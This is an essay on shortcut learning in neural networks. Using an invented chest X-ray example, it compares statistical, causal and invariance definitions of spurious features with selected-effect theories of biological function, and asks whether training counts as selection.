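# Shortcut or legitimate function: what theories of biological function say about features learned by neural networks

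## What is in dispute when a feature is called a shortcut

In machine learning, a shortcut is a pattern that a trained system relies on and that works on data like its training data but fails in other conditions its developers care about. The standard example is an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass they stand on, so it does well on ordinary farm photographs and badly on a cow at the beach. Researchers generally treat such reliance as a defect and call the pattern "spurious". But nothing in the training data specified that the classifier should rely on the cow instead. Training kept the grass pattern because relying on it produced right answers, which is also why it kept every other pattern in the classifier.

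Anyone who calls relying on the grass a mistake is therefore applying a standard that the training data do not contain. Philosophers of biology have asked a similar question for decades. They want to know what makes one effect of a body part its function and another a side effect, and most want an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. If they have found one, it might also help distinguish legitimate from illegitimate patterns in what a network relies on.

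### How a network comes to rely on a feature

A neural network maps an input, such as the pixels of an X-ray, to an output, such as a probability that the patient is ill. Mathematicians also call a mapping a function, but this sense of the word is unrelated to the biological function of a heart or kidney. The network's weights, a large set of adjustable numbers, determine which output each input produces. A feature is a property of the input that the network detects and that can affect its output, such as a fur texture, the outline of a wing or a bright spot in one corner.

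Developers once chose the features themselves. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) describes how they wrote code to extract whatever they judged relevant from the raw data, and so had to state their assumptions. Modern networks learn their features during training, and developers find out what those features are only afterwards, if at all.

Training requires examples with known answers and a measure of error, called the loss. The usual loss for classifiers is the cross-entropy, which for a single example is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.05 if the network gives the correct label a probability of 95%, and about 3 if it gives it 5%. Gradient descent lowers the average loss in small steps. At each step, a program computes the slope of the loss for every weight *w* (how fast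 the loss would rise if *w* rose a little) and replaces *w* with *w* − *η* × slope, where *η* is a small step size. After many steps, the network's output depends on some features and hardly at all on others. The output's reliance on a feature is called a learned dependency.

In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trace the problem to the optimisation procedure, which does not distinguish spurious attributes from others. They argue that a network will therefore favour any attribute that correlates strongly with the label and is easier to learn than the alternatives.

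Developers check the trained network on test data. They usually split one pool of examples at random into training and test data, so both come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of example has the same expected frequency in both. The inputs the network receives in deployment may come from a different distribution, for example because they were collected at another hospital, with another camera or in another year. Researchers call data that differ systematically from the training data "out-of-distribution".

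### Two cues in a chest X-ray

An invented case makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose a network has to sort chest X-rays into ill and healthy, and the two classes are equally common. Two features bear on the answer. The lesion cue, a shadow on the lung, matches the label in 80% of X-rays at every hospital: it is present in 80% of ill patients and absent in 80% of healthy ones. The token cue is the position of a small metal marker that technicians put at the edge of the picture. At the training hospital it matches the label in 95% of X-rays. At a new hospital it matches in 50%, which is no better than a coin. The two cues are independent given the label, so within either class, whether one cue is right reveals nothing about whether the other is. (The model for the story is a real pneumonia detector, which Zech and colleagues reported on in 2018.)

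Here is how three rules would fare, if each states the probabilities that are correct for the training hospital:

| The network relies on | Accuracy, training hospital | Accuracy, new hospital | Average loss, training hospital | Average loss, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion cue only | 80% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Token cue only | 95% | 50% | 0.20 | 1.52 |
| Both cues | 95% | 50% | 0.16 | 1.16 |

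A network that answered "50%" to every X-ray would have a loss of 0.69. At the new hospital, both rules that use the token have a higher loss than that.

Using both cues gains no accuracy over the token alone. The cues disagree in 23% of the training hospital's X-rays, and the token is right in 19 out of every 23 of these. The best rule for that hospital therefore always follows the token, and the lesion cue only raises or lowers the rule's confidence. Gradient descent minimizes the loss rather than the number of errors, so the network will still tend to learn the lesion cue. But adding the lesion cue to the token cuts the loss only from 0.20 to 0.16, whereas adding the token to the lesion cue cuts it from 0.50 to 0.16.

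A test set from the training hospital would only confirm the 95%. A network that follows the token gets every X-ray wrong in which the token indicates the wrong label, but those X-rays are only a twentieth of the test set. Ye and colleagues contrast the average with worst-group loss, the highest average loss in any group of examples that share both a label and a spurious attribute. Training against that measure would make the network rely less on the token, but someone would first have to define the groups, and so decide that the token is the spurious attribute. If that person defined the groups by lesion instead, the same method would make the network rely on the token rather than the lesion.

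### A definition by failure elsewhere

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the definition of a shortcut that later surveys build on. It arranges decision rules, which map inputs to outputs, in nested sets. The outermost set contains every possible rule. The next contains the rules that get the training examples right, and the one inside that contains the rules that also get new examples from the same distribution right. The innermost set contains the intended solution, which still works when the distribution changes. A shortcut is a rule that does well on test data like the training data but fails on out-of-distribution tests, revealing a mismatch between the intended solution and the learned one. On this definition, the shortcut is the network's reliance on the metal token, not the token itself.

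Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but it had learned to classify by position and did no better than chance when position no longer predicted the answer. At least three rules fit the training pictures: one based on shape, one on position and one on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People expect the network to use shape, but Geirhos and colleagues grant that a network could not possibly infer this expectation from the training data, and that which solution is intended is "in the eye of the beholder".

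They also recount a laboratory anecdote about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint. The experimenters had meant to study colour vision, so by their standard the rats had cheated, but smell was an effective way through the maze until the experimenters controlled for it.

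So the definition is only partly factual. We can measure whether accuracy drops at a new hospital, but somebody has to decide which hospitals to try and what would count as success there. Geirhos and colleagues themselves require a good out-of-distribution test to have a well-defined intended solution, so the intention has to be in place before the test can expose anything.

### Four complaints about one pattern

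Statisticians use "spurious" more narrowly, for a correlation that is non-causal and arises by chance or from a common cause. If machine-learning researchers meant the same thing, disputes over shortcuts would be disputes about causes, which are clear in principle even if hard to settle in practice. Bell and Wang examined what researchers do mean. They searched the Semantic Scholar database for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and retrieved 713 papers with at least one citation and an open PDF. From a random 200 of these they kept 49 as relevant, added 16 frequently cited works from the bibliographies, and coded the resulting 65 independently before agreeing on a set of categories. They then applied the categories to the remaining 513 papers, of which 222 were usable, bringing the total to 287.

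| Ground for judging a correlation | What the model should do | Papers, out of 287 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | Use correlations that hold on unseen data | 126 (44%) |
| Relevance | Use correlations that are relevant to the task | 104 (36%) |
| Harmfulness | Avoid correlations that are socially or ethically harmful | 80 (28%) |
| Human-likeness | Use correlations that a human would use for the task | 53 (18%) |
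| Causal definition | Use correlations that are causal | 12 (4%) |

A paper could fall under several headings, so the counts add up to more than 287. They cover the justifications researchers give in print, which may differ from how they decide things in the laboratory. Another pair of readers would no doubt have coded some papers differently, but even if Bell and Wang had missed two causal papers for every one they found, causal papers would still make up only about one in eight.

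Bell and Wang call the first four grounds "pragmatic frames" and use the metal token to show how they differ. All four count against relying on the token: it has nothing to do with lung disease, reliance on it does not carry over to new hospitals, no physician would diagnose by it, and the resulting misdiagnoses could hurt patients. But the frames can also disagree. Suppose the network in the two-cue example keeps the same weights and is used only at the training hospital, where nothing changes. The generalizability objection no longer applies, because the token will keep matching the label in 95% of the X-rays the network sees. If wrong diagnoses are the harm in question, the token is now the less harmful cue, since it misleads the network on 5 patients in 100, while the lesion cue alone would mislead it on 20. The objections from relevance and human-likeness still apply.

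In real cases, too, a feature can meet one criterion for being a shortcut and fail another. Online abuse falls heavily on minority groups, so mentions of those groups correlate with toxic posts, and Bell and Wang describe the correlation as true and stable. The pattern generalizes, but a filter that uses it will penalize innocent posts by and about the people it should protect. The correlation between tides and the brightness of the night sky, by contrast, is harmless. Both depend on the phase of the moon and neither causes the other, so the correlation is spurious in the statistician's sense, yet brightness would be a fair predictor of the tide. Judging features by whether humans use them raises a separate problem, because the makers of medical systems often want to outperform physicians, and a system limited to the physician's cues may not manage it.

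The relevance frame looks the most promising of the four as a general criterion. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, makes it precise by starting from a task and a set of input features that are relevant to solving it in the intended way. Any correlation between the target and a feature outside that set is spurious, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. The survey's running example is a classifier for landbirds and waterbirds. The water behind a bird is spurious if the task is to classify the bird by its body, but if the task is to classify it by habitat, the water is relevant and the body is spurious. The definition is exact once someone has supplied the relevant set, but it gives no method for choosing that set.

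Generalizability, the most popular ground for calling a feature a shortcut, is also underspecified. Bell and Wang point out that no mapping can generalize to every possible distribution, because any correlation breaks down in some distribution. Even the lesion cue would fail at a hospital where most shadows on the lung were old scars. Researchers who object that a dependency "does not generalize" have some range of conditions in mind, but they rarely state it in their papers.

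Bell and Wang conclude from this that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and more often reflects what a developer or user expects. That is well supported as an account of how researchers use the word, but it does not show that expectation is the only basis for calling a feature spurious. Researchers' four uses of the word might each capture part of a distinction that someone else has drawn properly.

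### Hearts pump, and they also thump

Every heartbeat moves blood and makes a noise. Biologists say that pumping is the heart's function and that the noise is a side effect. Nobody in the physical sciences, by contrast, holds that a river flows so that it can reach the sea, as Zerella (2025) observes in *Teleological Explanations*. The philosophical problem is to say what distinguishes the pumping from the noise. Usefulness cannot be the difference, because the noise can be useful too. A doctor who hears an irregular beat may save the patient's life, and Garson, in *Function and Teleology*, points out that the sound then helps to explain why that heart is still there. Whether the heart thereby acquires the function of making the sound is one of the puzzles he raises for theories that define function by a part's past.

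The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) lists three things philosophers ask of a theory of function. One is to separate functions from accidental benefits. Noses hold up spectacles, for example, but that is not what they are for. Another is to give functions a role in explanation, which on many accounts means explaining why the part is there at all. This is difficult because a part's effects come after the part itself. Zerella notes that an embryo's heart begins to form before there is any blood for it to pump, so its pumping cannot have brought it into being.

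The third demand is that a theory of function allow for malfunction. A diseased kidney that no longer filters blood still has the function of filtering it, which is why doctors say that something is wrong with the kidney. Garson contrasts the kidney with a camera. A broken camera falls short of the purpose its manufacturer gave it, but a kidney has no manufacturer to set such a standard.

These demands are widely accepted, but a theory of function can reject them. Robert Cummins rejects the third. His causal-role account identifies a part's function with its contribution to some capacity of the whole system, so on his view a heart that cannot circulate enough blood because it has a hole in it lacks that function. The rival selected-effect account, which defines a part's function by the past selection that kept the part, is meant to meet all three demands.

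The network's response to the token raises the same three questions. The first is which of its effects, if any, the response is for. It raises the estimated probability of illness for some patients, lowers the loss at the training hospital, distinguishes one group of X-rays from another, and uses a little electricity. A theory that can distinguish the heart's pumping from its thumping ought to be able to answer this question. The second is why the response exists, since no programmer put it there. The explanation presumably includes its effect on the loss during training. The third concerns the new hospital, where the network gets half its answers wrong. The right repair depends on whether the response has broken down or is still performing its function in a place where that no longer helps.

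If theories of function could answer these questions, the answers would depend on a network's history or its workings. A hospital, a developer and a regulator could then agree on which of the network's dependencies were legitimate even if they wanted different things from it. None of the four frames allows this. But at the training hospital, the token lowers the loss more than the lesion does. If an effect becomes a function because it helped to keep the part that produces it, then the response to the token is much more like the heart's pumping than like the noise the heart makes, and the shortcut would count as legitimate.

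## Statistical and causal definitions of spuriousness

Statistics and the theory of causation may already supply a standard, without help from biology. Researchers have defined a spurious feature as one that does not cause the label, one whose association with the label changes from place to place, or one that is not sufficient (in another version, not necessary) for the label. All three definitions are exact enough to test on the two cues in the chest X-ray. A good definition should count the metal token as spurious and the shadow on the lung as legitimate, without anyone first saying that the network's job is to look at lungs.

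### Features that do not cause the label

The statistician's definition is still in use. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), a paper on the stored memories of AI agents, represents causes as arrows in a graph and counts an association as spurious if no arrow corresponds to it. This definition works well for the association between cows and grass, since putting grass behind an animal does not make it a cow.

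The causal test works badly for the X-ray because the disease causes the shadow on the lung, not the other way around. If only causes of the label are legitimate, the network should ignore the shadow along with the token. *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment as an alternative to linear residualization* (2020) describes brain scans in the same way. Changes in the brain cause the patterns of pixels, so the pixels are "symptoms", much like a tremor in Parkinson's disease. Doctors usually diagnose by reasoning from effects back to causes, so a test that accepts only causes excludes most of the good evidence.

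Revising the definition to accept a causal arrow in either direction between feature and label can still leave a shortcut counted as legitimate. The shadow is legitimate under this definition because the illness causes it, and the token is spurious as long as its position and the illness merely share a common cause. But suppose that technicians X-ray the sickest patients in bed, and put the token on the other side when they do. The illness then causes the token's position, by way of the bed, so the definition counts the token as legitimate too. We could require the causal path to run through the lungs and not through the bed, but only because we already know what the diagnosis is about.

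The verdict also depends on what the label records. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) closes with an invented conversation between two students. One argues that in most image classification the image causes the label, because a person looks at the pixels and then writes the label down. The other points out that the label of an X-ray might instead be the result of a biopsy. The shadow on the X-ray is one of the label's causes if the label is a radiologist's opinion, but if the label is a biopsy result, the shadow is an effect of what the biopsy found. The images, the network and every number in the dataset could be the same in both cases.

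### Associations that stay the same everywhere

The main proposal of Arjovsky and colleagues is a different test, based on stability. A correlation is spurious, on their view, when we don't expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. To detect this, they keep training data from different environments (hospitals, countries, years) separate instead of shuffling them together. Let Φ be whatever a network extracts from its input. Φ passes the test if a single classifier built on top of it is the best possible one in every environment at once. For cross-entropy loss and two classes, this amounts to requiring that

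P(label | Φ = *h*)

be the same in all environments, for every value *h* that occurs in them.

The test gives the right result for both cues. The shadow passes because it means an 80% chance of illness at both hospitals, while the token fails because its reliability differs between them. Reaching these results doesn't require knowing the direction of causation.

What a network gives up by using only the stable cue can be worked out from the loss. At the training hospital, an ill patient is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely as a healthy one to have the token in the "ill" position, and 0.80/0.20 = 4 times as likely to have a shadow. The classes are equally common and the cues are independent given the label, so the odds multiply. If both cues indicate illness, the odds of illness are 19 × 4 = 76 to 1. If the cues disagree, the odds are 19 to 4 in favour of the token. The best combined classifier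 therefore has four cases, each with a loss of −ln *p*:

| Cues that match the true label | *p* | Loss | Share of X-rays, training hospital | Share of X-rays, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 76/77 | 0.013 | 76% | 40% |
| Token only | 19/23 | 0.191 | 19% | 10% |
| Lesion only | 4/23 | 1.749 | 4% | 40% |
| Neither | 1/77 | 4.344 | 1% | 10% |

Weighting each loss by its share gives the average:

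- Training hospital: 0.76 × 0.013 + 0.19 × 0.191 + 0.04 × 1.749 + 0.01 × 4.344 ≈ 0.16
- New hospital: 0.40 × 0.013 + 0.10 × 0.191 + 0.40 × 1.749 + 0.10 × 4.344 ≈ 1.16
- Lesion cue alone, either hospital: 0.80 × (−ln 0.80) + 0.20 × (−ln 0.20) ≈ 0.50

Most of the loss at the new hospital comes from the third row, where the classifier confidently follows the token even though the lesion cue is correct. Dropping the token raises the loss by 0.34 at the training hospital and lowers it by 0.66 at the new one. Averaged over all patients, the lesion cue alone therefore gives a lower loss only if more than about 34% of them go to the new hospital, and these figures don't determine how many will.

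Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, study this kind of problem with a binary label and two binary cues. Their problem is a simplified version of an experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues, who labelled handwritten digits by whether they were below 5, flipped a quarter of the labels at random, and coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% of the pictures in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test pictures. A network trained in the ordinary way was right 87.4% of the time in training and 17.1% in the test. A network trained for invariance was right 70.8% of the time in training and 66.9% in the test. Because of the flipped labels, no rule based on the digit alone could exceed 75%.

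That is an impressive result, since nobody told the program that colour was the spurious feature. The experimenters did tell it indirectly, though, by varying how reliable the colour was and holding the digit's reliability fixed. Had they done the reverse, the same test would have picked out colour as the stable feature and the digit as the spurious one. (Kamath and colleagues also found that the practical version of the method can miss the stable cue and generalize worse than ordinary training, even with infinitely many training environments. That is a fault in the algorithm and leaves the definition untouched.)

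Someone therefore has to choose the environments, and that choice affects whether even the shadow on the lung counts as spurious. A third hospital might screen the general public, where only 10% of people are ill. The shadow would still appear in 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. Out of 1,000 people, 80 ill ones and 180 healthy ones would have it, so a person with a shadow would have a 31% chance of being ill, down from 80%. Because this association has changed, the shadow is spurious under a literal reading of the definition. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) calls this a prevalence shift. We could instead require that the shadow's frequency among ill patients stay constant. But that requirement would fail under manifestation shift, which the paper also describes, where the disease itself shows up differently in the body.

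Arjovsky and colleagues limit which environments count. Their full set is meant to include hypothetical ones, even one in which we switch off the Sun, but they admit only "valid" changes. A valid change may alter how any of the inputs comes about, as long as the label still responds to its own causes in the same way on average. They state that a predictor which is invariant across all valid changes uses only the direct causes of the label. If the label is a biopsy result, that excludes the shadow again, because one valid change is to make shadows appear at random. The strictest form of the stability test therefore reduces to the causal test and has the same counterexample. A looser set of environments can allow the shadow, but then the choice of environments needs a justification. Bell and Wang note that researchers who ask for robustness to "natural" shifts still have to decide whether that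 means pictures from another city or from another continent.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) defines spuriousness by dividing the input into a core part and a spurious part. In training, the spurious part carries information about the target that the core part lacks; in deployment it carries none. The token meets this definition. At the training hospital, it can move the estimate for a patient with a shadow from 80% up to 99% or down to 17%, while at the new hospital the correct estimate stays at 80% wherever the token is. But if the hospital that trained the network is the only one to use it, the token is not spurious. The definition also excludes one of the best-known shortcuts in the field, colour in the coloured-digit experiment, because colour still carries information about the label in the test pictures, only in the opposite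 direction.

Tanaka and colleagues describe a case in which irrelevance can be proved. They trained models to predict which of two search programs would find the lower point in a mathematical landscape. Both programs use only comparisons of height, so stretching the height scale without changing the order of the points cannot affect which program wins. A model that used all the standard landscape features explained 85% of the variation in results on the original landscapes, but only 23% on stretched ones. A model limited to features that stretching doesn't change explained 45% on both. This is about as objective as a finding of spuriousness can be, but someone who will only ever meet landscapes like the original ones is still better off with the first model.

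### Necessary and sufficient features

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) starts with two words that researchers have treated as equally suspect. In film reviews, "Titanic" may correlate with a positive verdict because search engines return favourable reviews of famous films. The word "not" often correlates with a negative verdict, but adding or deleting it can reverse what a sentence means, so a competent reader has to use it while ignoring "Titanic".

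They separate the two cases with a pair of probabilities from the theory of causation:

- The **probability of necessity** applies to examples that have both the feature and the label. It is the probability that the label would change if the feature were replaced by something else that fits the context.
- The **probability of sufficiency** applies to examples that have neither. It is the probability that adding the feature would produce the label.

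The word "Titanic" scores at or near zero on both necessity and sufficiency, while "not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency, averaged over contexts. Both words are spurious by this definition, but only "Titanic" is irrelevant. This distinction matters in practice because removing a necessary feature from a network can hurt its accuracy.

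Proponents of the sufficiency definition concede that it may be too strict. Some context can change the effect of almost any word, which would make every feature spurious to some degree. They therefore tolerate features with low spuriousness, but don't say how low it must be. Context can also make a seemingly irrelevant feature relevant. In a review that describes a film as being on a level with *Titanic*, the verdict depends entirely on the title. *Probing the Probes* (2025), which is about how researchers locate concepts inside networks, uses only necessity and counts a feature as spurious if it predicts a concept without being causally necessary for it. Applied to reviews, that definition would not count "not" as spurious, although the sufficiency definition does.

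A more serious difficulty is that both probabilities depend on the labels of altered examples, which nobody has observed, so someone has to decide what those labels would be. For a film review, we can ask a reader. For an X-ray, the label could be the patient's actual condition or a radiologist's judgment. If it is the patient's condition, erasing the shadow from the picture or drawing one on it doesn't change the label, so the shadow scores zero on both probabilities, just as "Titanic" does. If it is the radiologist's judgment, the shadow scores well and the token doesn't, which is the result we wanted. But the test then measures which features radiologists rely on, so it is the human-likeness standard in a more technical form.

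### Is every single-word correlation spurious?

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the more radical position that in any task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. A fluent speaker knows that "amazing" can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, and so judges a review by how its words combine rather than by that word alone. They therefore define a competency problem as one in which no single feature gives any information about the label. With two labels, this means P(*y* | *xᵢ*) = 0.5 for every feature *xᵢ*.

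Real datasets do not look like this, and Gardner and colleagues offer a simple model of why. Suppose that the people who write the examples start from a balanced pool, but whenever "amazing" turns up in a negative example, they discard it with probability *r* and draw again. For every positive example with the word, they then keep 1 − *r* negative ones on average, so the positive share is 1/(2 − *r*). With *r* = 0.5, that is 67%. Collecting more data leaves the share at 67% and only makes the bias easier to detect. For a word that occurs 100 times, the share has to reach 75% to meet a strict statistical threshold (five standard errors from 50%), but for a word that occurs 10,000 times, 52.5% is enough. In a well-known dataset of sentence pairs, Gardner and colleagues found a very large number of words that exceed the threshold.

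The statistics are sound, but they depend on an assumption about the goal, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge. In the same set of reviews, the word "amazing" is a useful and legitimate feature if the aim is to classify film reviews accurately, but a spurious one, a "red herring", if the aim is to build a machine that understands how people express sentiment.

It is also unclear how far the argument should extend. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) extends it from single words to some combinations of words, arguing that a model able to exploit single words can exploit these combinations too. *UNMASK* (2026), which describes a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, defines a spurious correlation as any pairing of a label and an attribute of the text, not only a word, in which the attribute changes the label's probability. This is far too broad as a definition, though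 it is a reasonable way to list candidate shortcuts, and the method then tests which of them the classifier relies on. A shadow on the lung raises the probability of illness from 50% to 80%, so the definition would make it spurious at every hospital where it helps with diagnosis.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies to the claim that all single-word correlations have the same status. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" correlate with a positive verdict. It is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but hard to imagine many who use "amazing" as a complaint. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" also doesn't change the verdict, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

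Eisenstein uses a toy grammar to show that a feature can correlate with a label without affecting it, or the reverse. Every sentence in the grammar has a subject, a verb phrase that may be negated, and an adjective. The subject has no effect on the sentiment by construction, but it can still correlate with it, for example if "pizza" appears mostly in positive sentences. Now suppose the positive sentences are split evenly between "is delicious" and "isn't disappointing", and the negative ones between "is disappointing" and "isn't delicious". "Delicious" and "isn't" then each appear equally often in both classes, so neither word alone predicts the sentiment, even though changing either one flips it.

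The toy grammar also shows that the competency condition is hard to meet. Single words are uninformative only if writers negate exactly half of their sentences in each class, and larger grammars need many more such coincidences. Eisenstein concludes that we should worry about correlations that fail both tests, like that of "pizza", and that identifying them takes knowledge of the subject. The paper's central claim is that spuriousness has no meaningful definition without such knowledge. One of its results supports this claim. Much of the interest in spurious correlations in language began with complaints about negation words, but neither criterion can distinguish the negation from the adjective, so anyone who wants the network to rely on "delicious" and not on "isn't" needs a further reason.

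### Other definitions from 2026

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) states that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature, and proposes one based on a "ground truth" mapping from inputs to labels. Under this definition, a core feature sorts the examples exactly as the true labels do, while a feature can be a shortcut only relative to another feature. Feature A is a shortcut relative to feature B if the network wrongly separates pairs of examples that differ in A but agree in B more than pairs that differ in B but agree in A.

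Under this definition, a core feature is provably never a shortcut. But the shadow is not a core feature, because it matches the label only 80% of the time, and neither is the token. When no feature is perfect, whichever of the two cues a network relies on is a shortcut relative to the other. This is the result one would hope for if the network follows only the token, but it is odd if the network follows only the shadow.

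*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines spuriousness by comparing two sets of training data. Developers first train a language model on a broad collection of text, then fine-tune it on a narrower one. A correlation is spurious if two things, such as a task and the persona of whoever wrote the examples, are independent in the broad text but correlated in the narrow one. In the paper's phrase, spurious means surprising. With this definition, nobody needs to label the bad feature in advance. However, it treats any correlation already in the broad text as normal. The link between mentions of minority groups and online abuse is in that text, so it would not count as spurious. A newly discovered symptom of a disease, on the other hand, would look spurious until the broad text included it.

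Robots that follow written instructions are perhaps the easiest case. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) deals with networks that turn a camera picture and an instruction into movements. If a particular visual cue always accompanies one task in training, the network may learn to follow the cue and ignore the instruction. The test pairs the instruction for task A with the cue for task B. The standard is part of the input here, because the instruction states what the robot should do, whereas a chest X-ray comes with no such instruction. Even for the robot, the definition begins by dividing the picture into "task-relevant" information and a "task-irrelevant" cue, much as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* takes the set of relevant features as given.

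Each definition discussed here clearly classifies the metal token as spurious or not once someone has fixed part of the task. The causal test requires a decision about what the label stands for, and the stability test requires a list of hospitals. Testing for necessity and sufficiency requires someone to relabel the altered pictures, and whether "amazing" is a fair cue depends on whether the project is about reviews or about language. These choices can't be determined from the training data, which the combined rule fits better than the lesion cue alone. The choices depend on an idea of what the network is for, which the definitions were supposed to avoid relying on.

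## Selected effects: whether training gives features functions

According to selected-effect theories, a part's function is whichever effect of earlier parts of the same kind explains why selection kept them. If training is a kind of selection, we could use these theories to determine what a network's response to the metal token is for without asking its developers. But philosophers developed their definitions for hearts and wings, so whether training qualifies depends on the exact wording.

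### From Wright's definition to Garson's

Larry Wright proposed the forerunner of these theories in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it as two conditions. The function of X is Z if

- X is there because it does Z, and
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

We have hearts because they pump blood, and the pumping is a consequence of having a heart, so pumping meets both conditions. The thumping sound meets only the second, because it doesn't explain why we have hearts.

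Wright's conditions are too easy to meet, though. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) retells Christopher Boorse's counterexample of a leaking gas hose. The leak persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, yet poisoning people is not the leak's function. The definition also gives an odd result for a patient who survives because the sound of an irregular heartbeat alerted a doctor in time. Making that sound would count as a function of the heart, since the heart is still there because it made it.

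Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander dealt with such cases by bringing in ancestors. Christie, Brusse and colleagues, in *Are biological traits explained by their ‘selected effect’ functions?*, compare the main definitions. Millikan's, from 1984, applies to an item *m* that belongs to a family of copies sharing some character C. The item has the function F if

1. some of its ancestors did F;
2. C and F went together across a set of items that included those ancestors and other things without C, in part because C led the ancestors to do F; and
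3. a legitimate explanation of why *m* exists refers to this correlation, which either caused the copying of *m* or explains why its family spread.

The leak has no function on this definition because it isn't a copy of earlier leaks. The patient's heart is a copy, in the relevant sense, of earlier hearts, but their thumping doesn't explain why there are hearts today.

Neander's 1991 definition is more biological. A part's function is what parts of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors and their relatives to reproduce, and so caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the part. Peter Godfrey-Smith's 1994 version adds that the selection must be recent. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023) point out in *Biological functions are causes, not effects* that without this restriction, an ostrich's wings might still have the function of flying. Godfrey-Smith sets five conditions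 for a part to have the function F: (1) the part belongs to a family; (2) the family's members are components of "biologically real" systems; (3) the members share copied properties that can do F; (4) they exist now partly because earlier members succeeded under recent selection by contributing to the fitness of those systems; and (5) selection favoured the earlier members because they did F by means of the copied properties.

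Justin Garson's 2017 generalization of the selected effects theory no longer requires reproduction. It counts a thing's effect as a function if the effect contributed to that thing's differential reproduction or differential retention within a population. One of Garson's examples is the developing brain, which grows far more connections between neurons than it keeps. Connections that fire in step with their neighbours tend to survive. A surviving connection has outlasted other connections because of what it did, without reproducing. The definition refers to a population so that it doesn't cover everything that lasts. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but they don't form a population in Garson's sense, since no rock's survival depends on what happens to the others.

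Christie and colleagues distil the traditional versions into four conditions, which I paraphrase here for a variant of some character, such as stripes on a zebra:

1. Some ancestral populations contained more than one variant.
2. Having this variant caused some ancestors to produce the effect more often than those with other variants.
3. Producing the effect caused some of them to have more offspring than they would have had with another variant that existed in their population.
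4. Selection for the variant on this account has influenced how common it is today.

The heart's thump fails the third condition. Ancestors with stronger hearts may well have had louder ones, but the noise didn't bring them more offspring.

Applied to a trained network as they stand, the versions give different results:

| Version | What the past must contain | Does a network's response to a feature qualify? |
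|---|---|---|
| Wright, 1973 | The response persists because of its effect | Yes, but so does the gas leak |
| Millikan, 1984 | Copying explained by the effect | Yes, if an updated network is a copy of the previous one |
| Neander, 1991 | Natural selection of genes | No |
| Godfrey-Smith, 1994 | Recent selection in a biologically real system | No, because the network isn't biological |
| Garson, 2017 | Differential reproduction or retention in a population | Yes, if training involves a population |

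According to García-Valdecasas and Deacon, Godfrey-Smith suggested that behaviour learned by trial and error can have functions, because the learner keeps what is rewarded and drops the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* likewise allows functions to come from natural selection or "some other similar process". Whether training gives features functions therefore depends on whether it is similar enough to natural selection.

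### Whether gradient descent selects

Butlin argues that training is a form of selection. It preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifies those that have the wrong ones, just as natural selection preserves traits that help organisms reproduce. Both processes need something whose characteristics can persist or change, an environment, inputs from that environment, outputs that affect it, and feedback that determines which characteristics persist. The thing that changes is a population in evolution and a single system in learning. For the X-ray network, the environment is the hospital's training data and the feedback is the loss. On Butlin's account, when a characteristic has become stable in this way, its function is to bring about the effect that stabilised it.

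This builds on the work of Nicholas Shea, who counts both learning and natural selection as sources of function because both produce complex systems that bring about outcomes reliably in varied circumstances. He doesn't look for a single definition that covers both but excludes the gas leak. Their shared reliability is a reason to group them together, but someone who thinks that functions require rivals and offspring could accept everything Shea says about reliability and still disagree with the grouping.

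Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, make a similar case for language models. They argue that the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in reducing the loss during training. They see a crucial difference from evolution, in that mutations are random while gradient descent changes each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. But they don't think this matters for function, because both are optimization processes that create a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

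They are right that the changes needn't be random, since none of the definitions above restricts where new variants come from. But optimization alone isn't enough to give something a function. A ball rolling into a valley also follows the slope down to a minimum, and its position there has no function. Butlin replies that every real learning process is itself a product of evolution or design, so it already has a function that it can pass on, while the ball's rolling does not. For a network, though, that function comes from the people who designed the training, and selected-effect theories were supposed to explain functions without appealing to designers' intentions.

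The lack of competing variants is a bigger difference between training and natural selection than randomness is. Christie and colleagues' third condition involves a comparison with a variant that existed in the same population. Gradient descent works on one set of weights, and no network with the changed weights exists until an update creates it.

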